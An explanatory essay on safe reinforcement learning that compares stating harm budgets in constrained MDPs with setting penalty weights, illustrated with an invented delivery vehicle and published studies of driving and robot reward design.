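# Stating safety budgets versus stating exchange rates between reward and harm

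## Rewards, costs, budgets and penalty weights

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. The program can cause harm in pursuit of that score, so a designer who cares about the harm has to include it in the problem the program is given. One way is to state a budget, which is an upper limit on harm, such as three collisions a month. Another is to state an exchange rate, which is how much success at the task would make up for one collision.

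Advocates of safety budgets hold that people can state and check a limit in ordinary units but cannot say how much reward would offset a collision. Critics reply that any limit tight enough to restrain the program implies an exchange rate between reward and harm, so a designer who picks the limit sets that rate without examining it.

### How an agent learns from reward

The agent is the part of the system that makes decisions, and its environment is everything those decisions act on. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward, that represents success at the task. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can involve chance. For example, the agent might brake with 90% probability and swerve with 10% probability.

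One run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. The same policy earns different returns on different runs, because traffic varies and the policy may choose actions partly at random. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over very many runs. The training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that tended to precede high returns, without anyone telling the agent which actions were right. Outcomes that the designer left out of the reward don't influence what the agent learns.

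Most designers who want a safe agent include a safety term in the reward. The reward in *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) is typical. The vehicle earns 1.5 for each unit of distance along its lane, up to 0.5 per step for speed, and 10 for reaching its destination. It loses 5 for a collision. One collision therefore cancels half the reward for arriving, or the distance reward for a little over three units of travel.

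### Two ways of writing down harm

The cost is a number that counts or scores harm separately from the reward, which makes it easier to compare budgets with exchange rates. In the simplest case, it is 1 when something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. We write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost.

A designer who works with exchange rates multiplies the cost by a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward:

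$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi)$$

The number $w$ is the penalty weight. Its unit is reward per unit of cost. If the reward counts deliveries and the cost counts collisions, $w$ is in deliveries per collision. The penalty weight is therefore the exchange rate as it appears in the training code. If there are several kinds of harm, each needs a weight. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) describes a video-game character that must reach a goal while keeping a marker in view, staying out of lava and not running out of energy. Its reward has three penalty weights, and the designer has to set each one correctly relative to the goal and the other two.

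A designer who works with budgets leaves the reward alone and restricts which policies are admissible:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $d$ is the budget, measured in the same unit as cost, such as collisions per month, without reference to reward. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is the step-by-step problem described above, assuming that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.) The standard reference is Altman (1999). *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, that optimises one of them while keeping the others within limits.

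*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, did much to make CMDPs a general language for safety requirements. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to set up the problem of agents that must avoid harm while they learn, and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Safety Gym supplies the costs but no value for $d$, which Ray and colleagues call "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that a person picks before training starts.

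The two formulas treat small amounts of harm differently. Under a penalty weight, every collision lowers the score, including the first. Under a budget of three expected collisions, a policy with one expected collision gets no credit for having fewer than a policy with three.

The budget also limits an average, so a vehicle can stay within a budget of three collisions a month and still have more in some months. If its collisions happen independently and average three a month, about 35% of months will have four or more. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* covers two stricter kinds of limit alongside the limit on expected cost in the formula above. Chance constraints cap the probability of exceeding a threshold, and almost-sure constraints rule out exceeding it, except in events of probability zero.

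### A delivery vehicle

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, sketches a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The following invented example puts numbers to a similar case. A delivery vehicle can drive in three modes, with these expected results over one month:

| Mode | Deliveries | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
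| Slow | 1,000 | 1 |
| Medium | 1,400 | 3 |
| Fast | 1,600 | 8 |

The vehicle may also mix modes. If it drives at medium speed for four fifths of the month and fast for the rest, it will make 1,440 deliveries and have 4 collisions on average.

Suppose the reward is 1 per delivery, the cost is 1 per collision, and the company decides that a collision is as bad as losing 100 deliveries. With $w = 100$, slow driving scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, medium scores 1,400 − 300 = 1,100, and fast scores 1,600 − 800 = 800, so medium is best. Going from slow to medium adds 400 deliveries and 2 collisions, or 200 deliveries per extra collision, which is more than the 100 needed to make up for one. Going from medium to fast adds only 40 deliveries per extra collision, which is too few.

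Now suppose the company doesn't say what a collision is worth and instead sets a budget of 3 collisions a month. Fast driving exceeds the budget. Slow and medium driving both stay within it, and medium makes more deliveries. A mix of slow and fast driving that averages 3 collisions would make only about 1,170 deliveries. So "100 deliveries per collision" and "at most 3 collisions a month" lead to the same driving, although they look like quite different decisions.

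A budget does not always have an exactly matching penalty weight. With a budget of 4, the vehicle does best with the mix of medium and fast driving above, but no penalty weight makes that mix the only best choice. Under a fixed penalty weight, a mix scores the weighted average of the scores for medium and fast driving, so it can never beat the better of the two. At most, a penalty weight can make medium and fast driving tie, and then every mix of them ties as well, including mixes that break the budget.

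This is a general feature of CMDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, while the best policy in a CMDP may have to. The post counts this against a strong reading of the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. For the delivery company the difference is small, and a manager who is happy with one of the three pure modes will never notice it.

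### What happens when the reward changes scale

A more practical difference appears when someone edits the reward. Suppose a programmer raises the vehicle's reward from 1 point per delivery to 10, perhaps to fit in with other software, and leaves the penalty at 100 points per collision. The roads are the same, and nobody at the company has changed their mind about collisions.

| Reward and penalty | Slow | Medium | Fast | Highest score |
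|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per delivery, 100 per collision | 900 | 1,100 | 800 | Medium |
| 10 points per delivery, 100 per collision | 9,900 | 13,700 | 15,200 | Fast |
| 10 points per delivery, 1,000 per collision | 9,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 | Medium |

The vehicle now drives fast and has 8 collisions a month instead of 3. Multiplying the reward by $k$ while leaving the penalty weight $w$ alone ranks policies in the same order as keeping the reward and dividing $w$ by $k$. Here $k$ is 10, so although the penalty is still 100 in the code, a collision now counts as much as 10 deliveries, which is less than the 40 deliveries that fast driving gains for each extra collision. The programmer has to raise the penalty to 1,000 to restore the old behaviour. A budget of 3 collisions would not need to change, because it doesn't depend on the reward.

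The example shows only that a penalty weight depends on the scales of both reward and cost, while a budget depends on the scale of cost alone. The programmer's mistake was to write down a number without units. If the company had recorded its decision as "100 deliveries per collision", anyone changing the points could have converted the weight. Budgets can go wrong in a similar way. If the programmer started scoring each collision as 10 units of cost and left $d$ at 3, even slow driving would break the limit.

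In real projects the reward often has no unit as plain as a delivery. The driving reward quoted earlier adds up distance, speed and arrival, so "5 points per collision" does not convert into any single quantity a passenger or regulator would recognise. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the reward included terms for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as terms for outcomes. Each such behaviour term changes what a point is worth, and therefore what the collision penalty means.

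Reward scale also causes trouble for budgets, though later, during training. Many algorithms enforce a budget by raising and lowering a penalty weight until the agent meets the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that the weight such an algorithm needs depends on the size of the reward relative to the cost, and that training runs differed dramatically when only the scale of the reward changed. A correction that balances the influence of reward and cost on each update made the runs nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. The budget therefore means the same thing when the reward changes scale, but without such a correction, training may reach the limit less smoothly.

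### Reading the exchange rate out of a reward

A penalty weight can be interpreted even in a complicated reward. Knox and colleagues interpreted several published rewards by comparing a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. For each reward, they calculated how often the car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked, and expressed the result in kilometres per collision. The same calculation is simple for the delivery vehicle because a parked vehicle scores zero. With the original weight, driving scores better than staying parked if the vehicle makes more than 100 deliveries per collision, and the programmer's edit lowers that threshold to 10.

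The calculation was possible for nine of the published rewards. Seven of them ranked the trip with the crash above staying parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would have scored as well as a parked one.

One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. Keeping collision penalties low can also help during training, because a clumsy agent facing a heavy penalty may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the designer should start the penalty low and raise it to its true value as the agent improves, since the true reward describes the task, and the task does not change with the agent's skill. Even so, I find it hard to believe that many of these designers would have endorsed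 the exchange rates they published.

A designer can therefore translate a penalty weight into ordinary units after the fact, and can also work back from a budget to the exchange rate it implies, which economists call its shadow price. The dispute is about which of the two numbers a person can responsibly state before making either calculation, with reasons that somebody else could check, and whether stating one really avoids stating the other.

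## The argument that weights cannot be chosen in advance

The usual case for budgets starts from a practical complaint. A designer has to fix a penalty weight before training and finds out what it does only afterwards. Ray and colleagues gave the complaint its standard form in 2019, and OpenAI put it more simply with the example of a car that pays a fine for every collision. In steps, the argument is:

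1. The designer knows what level of harm is acceptable, such as a number of collisions a month.
2. A designer who uses a penalty weight has to choose it before training, without knowing which weight will produce that level.
3. Nobody can check whether a weight matches a level without training an agent.
4. Wrong guesses are expensive. With too small a penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with too large a one it may learn nothing useful.
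5. So the designer should state the level and let the training algorithm find the weight.

In the driving example from OpenAI's announcement, a designer can set a fixed fine for collisions at the start. If the reward for trips is high enough, reckless driving can then earn more than careful driving even after the fines. The designer can instead set a budget, which is an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

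### From weights to behaviour and back

Ray and colleagues word the third premise carefully. They write that there is no "invertible map" between the desired safety specification and the correct trade-off parameter that anyone can check before training. The delivery vehicle from the previous section shows what that means. Its three driving modes have known results, so anyone can work out how it will drive at each penalty weight:

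| Penalty weight (deliveries per collision) | Best choice | Collisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Fast | 8 |
| 40 to 200 | Medium | 3 |
| 200 to 1,000 | Slow | 1 |
| Above 1,000 | Stay parked | 0 |

The table is harder to read from right to left than from left to right, because a company that wants 3 collisions can use any weight from 40 to 200, and a company that would accept 4 has no matching row. The bigger problem is that the table exists only because the example supplies the deliveries and collisions for each mode. In a real project, training is supposed to discover those numbers.

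The range of weights that produces each driving style also changes when the available rewards change. Suppose a better route planner raises fast driving to 2,000 deliveries a month, still with 8 collisions. Fast driving now gains 120 deliveries over medium driving for each extra collision, so a weight of 100 produces fast driving instead of medium, while a budget of 3 collisions still produces medium driving. Ray and colleagues conjecture that safety requirements carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building.

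But whether the company should be glad of this depends on the first premise. If it thinks a collision is as bad as losing 100 deliveries, it should want the vehicle to switch to fast driving, which brings 600 more deliveries for 5 more collisions. Its budget of 3 is then wrong, and it had no way of knowing that before training. Choosing a budget when you know only the exchange rate is therefore as hard as choosing a weight when you know only the level of collisions you want.

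The argument therefore favours budgets only for designers who start with a level in mind. Ray and colleagues think designers of safe systems usually do, since safety engineers work by keeping a system away from hazards. They argue that most safety metrics reach a point beyond which reducing them further makes no useful difference.

They also raise another objection to fixed weights: a weight can produce a safe agent by the end of training and still permit any number of accidents along the way. They say that constraints solve this problem too, which seems too generous, because they concede in the same paper that the CMDP framework does not by itself provide a way to stay within the limit during training. Whether an agent stays within it depends on the algorithm, so this objection does little to support stating a budget.

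### Predicting behaviour and valuing harm

"Designers cannot choose the weight in advance" can mean two things. The prediction claim is that a designer who knows what behaviour they want cannot tell which weight will produce it. The valuation claim is that a designer cannot say how much reward would make up for a given harm.

More training runs solve the prediction problem. After enough of them, the delivery company has the table above and can look up a weight that gives 3 collisions. But the table doesn't help it decide whether a collision is as bad as losing 50 deliveries or 300. A company with a firm view on that question can set its weight and train once. It can't predict how the vehicle will drive, but it doesn't need to, because if training goes well, the result is the best available by the company's own judgement.

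The two claims support budgets for different reasons. If only the prediction claim is true, a budget saves labour, because the algorithm automates a search that a patient person could do by hand. If the valuation claim is true, a budget lets the designer avoid a question they cannot answer, though critics would say it settles that question without the designer considering it. OpenAI's remark that "we don't have to pick trade-offs" could express either claim. The car example supports only the prediction claim, because the algorithm adjusts the fine to meet a standard that somebody has already set.

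### Searching for a weight

Roy and colleagues measured how quickly the search for penalty weights grows. On its way to the goal, their video-game character had to look at the marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% and have energy left 99%. They tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale, and trained a new agent for every combination. This took 7 training runs for one requirement, 49 for two and 343 for all three. Each agent trained for 3 million steps and then played 1,000 test episodes.

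When the only requirement concerned the marker, all seven weights produced agents that met it, and many of those agents were also good at reaching the goal. When Roy and colleagues added the lava requirement, only 2 of the 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. One had weights of 0.1 for looking away and 2 for lava, and the other had weights of 0.25 and 1. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents succeeded.

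The number of requirements is only part of the explanation. Looking at a marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, but avoiding the lava often does. The count of 0 out of 343 also doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist. Seven values across a hundredfold range is a coarse grid, and Roy and colleagues point out that current algorithms can fail to find a good policy even when the reward is right. Still, an engineer who ran all 343 trainings would have ended up without an acceptable policy.

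These searches support the prediction claim. Roy and colleagues fixed the 90% and 99% targets beforehand and asked only which weights would reach them. They did not consider how a second in the lava should be weighed against reward.

Stating the three levels didn't make training simple either. Roy and colleagues recommend an algorithm that adjusts the weights automatically, but they had to modify it to handle several requirements at once. If the agent takes a long time to learn to meet a requirement, the weight on that requirement can grow so large that training becomes unstable, so they made all the weights share a fixed total. That could leave too little weight for the main task, so they made success at the task a requirement too.

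In *Position* (2025, since revised), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien also examine how much training it takes to search for a weight. Their experiments use classifiers, neural networks that sort examples into categories, so there is no agent or environment. In one experiment, at least half of the network's parameters had to be zero, which reduces the memory and computation the network needs. They first tried a weight that left 85% of the parameters in use and another that left 25%, then tried weights in between. The fifth of these came within one percentage point of 50%, so the search took seven training runs. A constrained method can reach the target in one. In their timing tests, a constrained run took 1.6% longer than a fixed-weight run on the sparsity task and 5.2% longer on another task, so the extra time per run offsets little of the saving.

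Their other experiment required a classifier to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, with a high of 54% at a weight of 1. The next weight, 2.15, and all larger ones gave an average of 75% or more, so no weight landed on the 70% target. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a constrained method, where the step size sets how fast the penalty weight changes in response to a violation. Fifteen of the 20 hit the target, and the five smallest failed because the weight rose too slowly. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate at the target, against 74% for the classifier trained with the fixed weight that came closest.

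The difference is large, but the comparison slightly favors the constrained method, which receives the 70% target as an input when a fixed weight does not. Ramirez and colleagues accept in a footnote that a finer sweep may well find a weight between 1 and 2.15 that works, and a few more training runs in that range would probably have been enough. The experiment measures how much work it takes to find a weight, which is manageable for a small classifier that trains in seconds but might not be for an agent that takes days to train.

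In some problems no amount of searching will help. Ramirez and colleagues give a small mathematical example, in which the designer chooses a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to make a loss of $\cos x$ as small as possible while keeping $\sin x$, which stands for harm, below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where the loss is about 0.87. With a penalty weight $c$ the problem becomes

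$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \; \cos x + c \sin x$$

The graph of this sum is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. For any $c$ below 1 the solution is $x = \pi/2$, where the harm is 1. For any $c$ above 1 it is $x = 0$, where the harm is 0 and the loss is 1. Raising the weight therefore makes the harm jump from 1 to 0, and no weight gives a harm of 0.5. A constrained method can find $x = \pi/6$, where the harm is 0.5, though the simplest version fails to converge here and needs an extra term to damp the swings in its weight.

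An agent that can act at random could choose between the two ends by tossing a fair coin. Its average harm would be 0.5 and its average loss would also be 0.5, which is better than $\pi/6$. But no weight makes the coin toss the only best choice, for the same reason that no weight made the delivery vehicle's mix of medium and fast driving the only best choice.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints only for requirements that are not negotiable, so they take the argument's first premise as given. They also think that stating a level for these requirements makes developers easier to hold to account. They reserve penalties for preferences that a designer is willing to trade.

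### When almost any weight works

Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, found much more room for error. They trained a simulated human arm with 26 muscles on tasks such as pressing whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward combined a bonus for success, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort. They held the other two weights at 1 and tried bonus weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 8, 50 and 100. From 0.5 upwards, a 200-fold range, the arm pressed the right button every time, except with one version of the effort penalty, which was based on changes in joint torque. With a bonus weight of 0 or 0.25, the arm usually approached the button but failed to press it.

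This result is more consistent with the others than it looks. The bonus and the distance penalty both push the arm towards the button, so they seldom conflict, and a bigger bonus can't make the arm succeed too much. A weight for the marker in the video game was easy to find for a similar reason. Finding a weight is hard when the requirement interferes with the task and too large a weight has bad consequences. Both conditions probably hold for a collision penalty for a delivery vehicle. None of the weights in the arm study concerned harm.

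Selder and colleagues give some reason to doubt the third premise. They had to train more than 500 policies, at 12 to 72 hours each, to learn how wide the range was. But they turned the results into guidelines, which also worked for typing on a keyboard and driving a toy car by remote control. The next person to simulate an arm can use these guidelines to choose sensible weights before training. Ramirez and colleagues say that weights rarely transfer between problems. That may be true in general, but weights may still transfer within some families of similar tasks.

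### Practitioners writing rewards by hand

Grid searches show how many weights fail, but skilled people don't choose weights that way. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), studied how experts choose them. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

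The reward consisted of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, yet 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to the experts' tendency to score each situation by how good it seemed, when the algorithm adds up the scores over the whole episode. An expert who thinks that being hungry but not thirsty is nearly as good as being fed might give it nearly as many points. The agent may then earn the most reward by standing by the water and drinking for all 200 steps.

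In 2023, Booth and colleagues compared thousands of rewards under different algorithms and settings, and found that a reward's rank under one algorithm or group of settings was largely unrelated to its rank under another. In their study with experts, 68% wrote rewards that suited the algorithm or settings they had chosen but did worse with others. People who have found a weight that works may therefore need to choose a new one if they change the algorithm.

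Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, gave people an easier task in the same grid world. Eleven practitioners saw 12 sample runs, ranked to represent the preferences of an expert in the task, and had to pick the better of two finished reward functions. Without help, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they had an alignment score for each reward function, and 95% when they also had a chart.

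The alignment score compares a person's ranking of sample runs with the ranking by reward. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car whose reward is 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. With that one disagreement among six pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

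The car example also shows how a comparison can reveal a valuation. Anyone who would rather stay parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash has implied, without naming a figure, that the penalty for a crash should be more than 90 points, because at 90 the gamble has an expected value of zero.

A later study is closer to choosing weights in advance. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a standard test task in which a craft has to land between two flags. The participants saw pairs of sample landings with the expert's preferences and could change the weights as often as they liked, but they trained no agents while doing so. Everyone saw the return that their current weights gave each sample, and six also saw the alignment score.

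Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time without the score and 63% of the time with it. People made about 50 adjustments without the score and 44 with it, so even the better group needed many adjustments. The groups were tiny, and the standard error for the five people without the score was as large as the average itself, 0.20, which means that nearly all the successful landings in that group came from one person's weights. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but its size is very uncertain.

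All of these studies support the prediction claim. The researchers had told the participants the goal, so the participants' difficulty was in writing numbers that would produce it. The two studies with alignment scores also narrow the third premise. Only training shows how an agent will behave under a given weight, but anyone can check before training whether the weight ranks sample outcomes sensibly, and this check seems to help.

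Some contrary evidence comes from people with no background in AI. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked participants to write specifications that would lead an agent to behave in a given way, either by describing the desired end state or by assigning rewards. Participants did about equally well with both methods, both at writing specifications and at working out what behaviour a given specification would produce, but they strongly preferred describing goals.

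Rani and colleagues call their study preliminary, and its tasks were simple ones in which the result of every action was certain. A goal also differs from a budget, since it describes where the agent should end up and doesn't limit harm along the way. But the study is evidence against any general view that people can't work with rewards. It also suggests that people's preference for outcomes over numbers is weak evidence that they are better at specifying outcomes.

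### What published collision penalties amount to

None of the studies so far asked anyone what a harm is worth. Knox and colleagues come closer with the break-even distances for published driving rewards described in the previous section. To find the distance for a reward, they first solve for the probability of success, $p$, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

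At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip before the crash itself. The distance per collision is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) \times \text{trip length}$$

The shorter the distance, the more crashes the reward tolerates.

One of the rewards, from 2018, is for a car crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a turn of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

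| Trip | Time penalty | Outcome | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The break-even probability of a successful turn is (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.835. That is roughly five successful turns for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 km. Under this reward, a car that crashes on one turn in seven scores higher than a car that waits.

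The penalty is less strict than it looks in the code, where it is ten times the reward for getting across. This is partly because waiting the full 20 seconds loses a point, but without that deduction the break-even distance would still be only about 0.26 km.

The most cautious of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could analyse breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. (Their appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, which doesn't produce this distance, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, which does.) The drunk teenage driver from the previous section, who crashes 2,000 times less often, would therefore cover around 2,000 km per collision. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would cover roughly 75,000 km. For the intersection reward to break even at the drunk teenager's 2,000 km, its collision penalty would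 have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

The published weights are bad valuations of a collision, but they don't show that the designers would have answered a direct question about its value equally badly. The designers probably weren't trying to value a collision when they chose the weights. Researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and in every case they had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. A penalty reached this way is poor evidence of what its designer thinks a crash is worth. Even so, anyone could have found the problem before training by doing the arithmetic on the weights.

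Knox and colleagues' own attempt to design a driving reward supports the valuation claim better. Breaking the law can lead to fines, hours lost in court or time in prison, and they found no obvious way to convert one into another. They also had trouble measuring success. Their first measure was the share of the route that the car completes, which gives the same score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. For their own commutes, they would certainly prefer the second car. So a designer may be unable to weigh a collision against reward partly because the reward doesn't consistently measure anything they care about.

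Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. The reward would be the expected change in net profit across everyone affected, including people outside the car. They were surprised by how many outcomes already had a usable price. For the risk of death, they point to the value of a statistical life, which government agencies use to price small reductions in that risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020. If this approach works, the valuation claim is too strong for harms that public bodies have already priced, although the designer would be using an existing valuation rather than making one. Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving agent this way.

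## Whether budgets come in natural units

Knox and colleagues had to search for a unit in which a designer could express the harm of a collision. Advocates of budgets hope to avoid that search by stating limits in ordinary units, which works when the cost is easy to count, as collisions are. But the cost in a CMDP can be any function of what the agent does, so a limit may not have a natural unit. A limit of −3 on such a cost may be as hard to interpret as a penalty weight.

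### From a sum of costs to a share of time

Roy and colleagues restrict the cost so that the budget always has a readable unit. Their indicator cost is 1 at every step where the agent shows a particular behaviour, such as standing in lava, and 0 at every other step. The expected total cost usually includes a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes each step count a little less than the one before:

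$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t\right]$$

The expected value of a number that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the expected cost at step $t$ is the probability that the agent is in the lava at step $t$. The largest total the agent could run up, by standing in the lava throughout, is $Z = \sum_t \gamma^t$. Dividing by $Z$ gives

$$\frac{J_c(\pi)}{Z} = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(\text{in lava at step } t)}{\sum_t \gamma^t}$$

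This is a weighted average of probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is the chance that the agent is in the lava at a randomly chosen step, with earlier steps more likely to be chosen. The budget $J_c(\pi) \le d$ therefore limits that chance to $d/Z$. Without discounting, an episode of 1,000 steps has $Z = 1{,}000$, so a budget of 10 lets the agent spend at most 1% of its time in the lava, on average.

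Discounting makes the share harder to interpret. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $Z$ is about 100, so ten steps in the lava at the start of the episode count as 9.6% of the time, and ten steps at the end count as 0.0005%. Roy and colleagues avoid this by taking an undiscounted average over all the steps in a batch of experience.

The designer now knows before training that the limit must lie between 0 and 1, and what each value would mean. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer subtracts the indicator from 1, so that "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". According to Roy and colleagues, the limit matches how often the agent shows the behaviour only if the limit binds and training finds a policy that meets it. If the limit doesn't bind, the agent will show less of the behaviour than the limit allows.

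A limit on the share of time suits conditions that last, such as being in lava or out of energy, better than it suits events. If a car chooses an action ten times a second and a collision takes up one step, a limit of one collision per 1,000 hours becomes one step in 36 million. The share can also fall without any reduction in harm. A character that spends 2 steps of a 100-step trip in lava breaks a 1% limit, but it can meet the limit by waiting somewhere safe for another 100 steps. A reward for arriving quickly discourages this.

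### How researchers choose the number

Roy and colleagues concede that intuition alone is often a poor guide to a CMDP's thresholds, which is partly why they proposed indicator costs. They point to Zhang and colleagues (2020), who first trained an agent with no limit to see what costs it incurred, then chose limits in a suitable range. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise write that the threshold "often requires much tuning" and prior knowledge of the environment.

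These designers have to train agents before they can choose a limit, and advocates of budgets complain that penalty weights require the same thing. A limit chosen this way also depends on the reward. If a designer rewards an agent more for speed, the unrestricted agent will collide more often and the range of plausible limits will move up, although nobody has become more tolerant of collisions.

Safety Gym shows that an indicator cost doesn't guarantee a meaningful limit either. Its costs are 0 or 1 and its episodes last 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues set $d = 25$ in every constrained experiment, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps, and they give no reason for the figure. This is defensible in a benchmark, because to compare algorithms they needed only a common limit that would restrain the agents, whether or not anyone would accept it in a real robot.

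The same limit of 25 applied to a simple robot heading for a goal past a few hazards and to a four-legged robot pressing buttons among crowds of moving obstacles. Agents trained with one constrained algorithm earned on average 51% of an unconstrained reference agent's return on the nine sparser tasks and 15% on the nine denser ones. Some of that drop may have occurred because the denser tasks are harder to learn at all, but the limit was evidently much more demanding in some environments than in others. The number is also an ambiguous description of behaviour, because the cost counts steps and not incidents. A cost of 25 could mean one slow drive through a hazard or 25 brief touches.

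A limit of zero is an exception because, if harm can't be negative, it means the same thing in every unit. Ganai and colleagues object that designers usually set the threshold above zero, which tolerates some violations on average and doesn't suit a requirement such as never hitting anyone. Their method requires zero future violations wherever the agent can achieve that. In a random environment the agent sometimes can't, so the method also estimates the probability that the agent will ever violate the requirement, and it gives more weight to limiting total damage in situations where that probability is high. The delivery company could meet a limit of zero only by leaving the vehicle parked, so to make any deliveries it has to choose a positive limit, which requires a unit.

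### Per month, per delivery or per kilometre

Even a limit on collisions needs a denominator:

| Mode | Collisions a month | Collisions per 1,000 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1.0 |
| Medium | 3 | 2.1 |
| Fast | 8 | 5.0 |

Limits of 3 collisions a month and 3 per 1,000 deliveries both rule out fast driving. If the company doubles the vehicle's working hours, medium driving produces 2,800 deliveries and 6 collisions a month, which breaks the monthly limit but leaves the rate per delivery unchanged. People who live along the route would probably care more about the monthly figure, while a customer comparing couriers might prefer the rate per delivery. The limit per delivery also allows three more collisions for every extra 1,000 deliveries, so the designer still has to compare harm with success at the task, which a budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

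A limit per kilometre has the same weakness as a limit on the share of time. If medium driving covers 7,000 km a month with three collisions, its rate is 0.43 collisions per 1,000 km. Adding 3,000 km of detours on empty roads lowers the rate to 0.30, but there are still three collisions.

Ray and colleagues met this problem when they decided how to score harm during training. They divide the total cost by the number of steps, a choice they call "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They argue that a rate is more intuitive than a total and allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They concede that averaging over a very long run can hide harm done early, and that a run with wildly swinging costs can have the same rate as a steady one.

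The time horizon matters too. A limit of 36 collisions a year allows the same yearly total as a limit of 3 a month, but it would let the vehicle average 14 in December and 2 in each of the other months.

Averaging over situations can also hide a high collision rate in one of them. Suppose that, of the 1,400 deliveries under medium driving, 1,300 use wide roads and result in 1 collision, while the other 100 are near a school and result in 2. The overall rate is 2.1 per 1,000 deliveries, but the rate near the school is 20. A limit on the overall rate gives the vehicle no incentive to be especially careful near the school, unless that happens to be the way to meet the limit with the least loss of reward.

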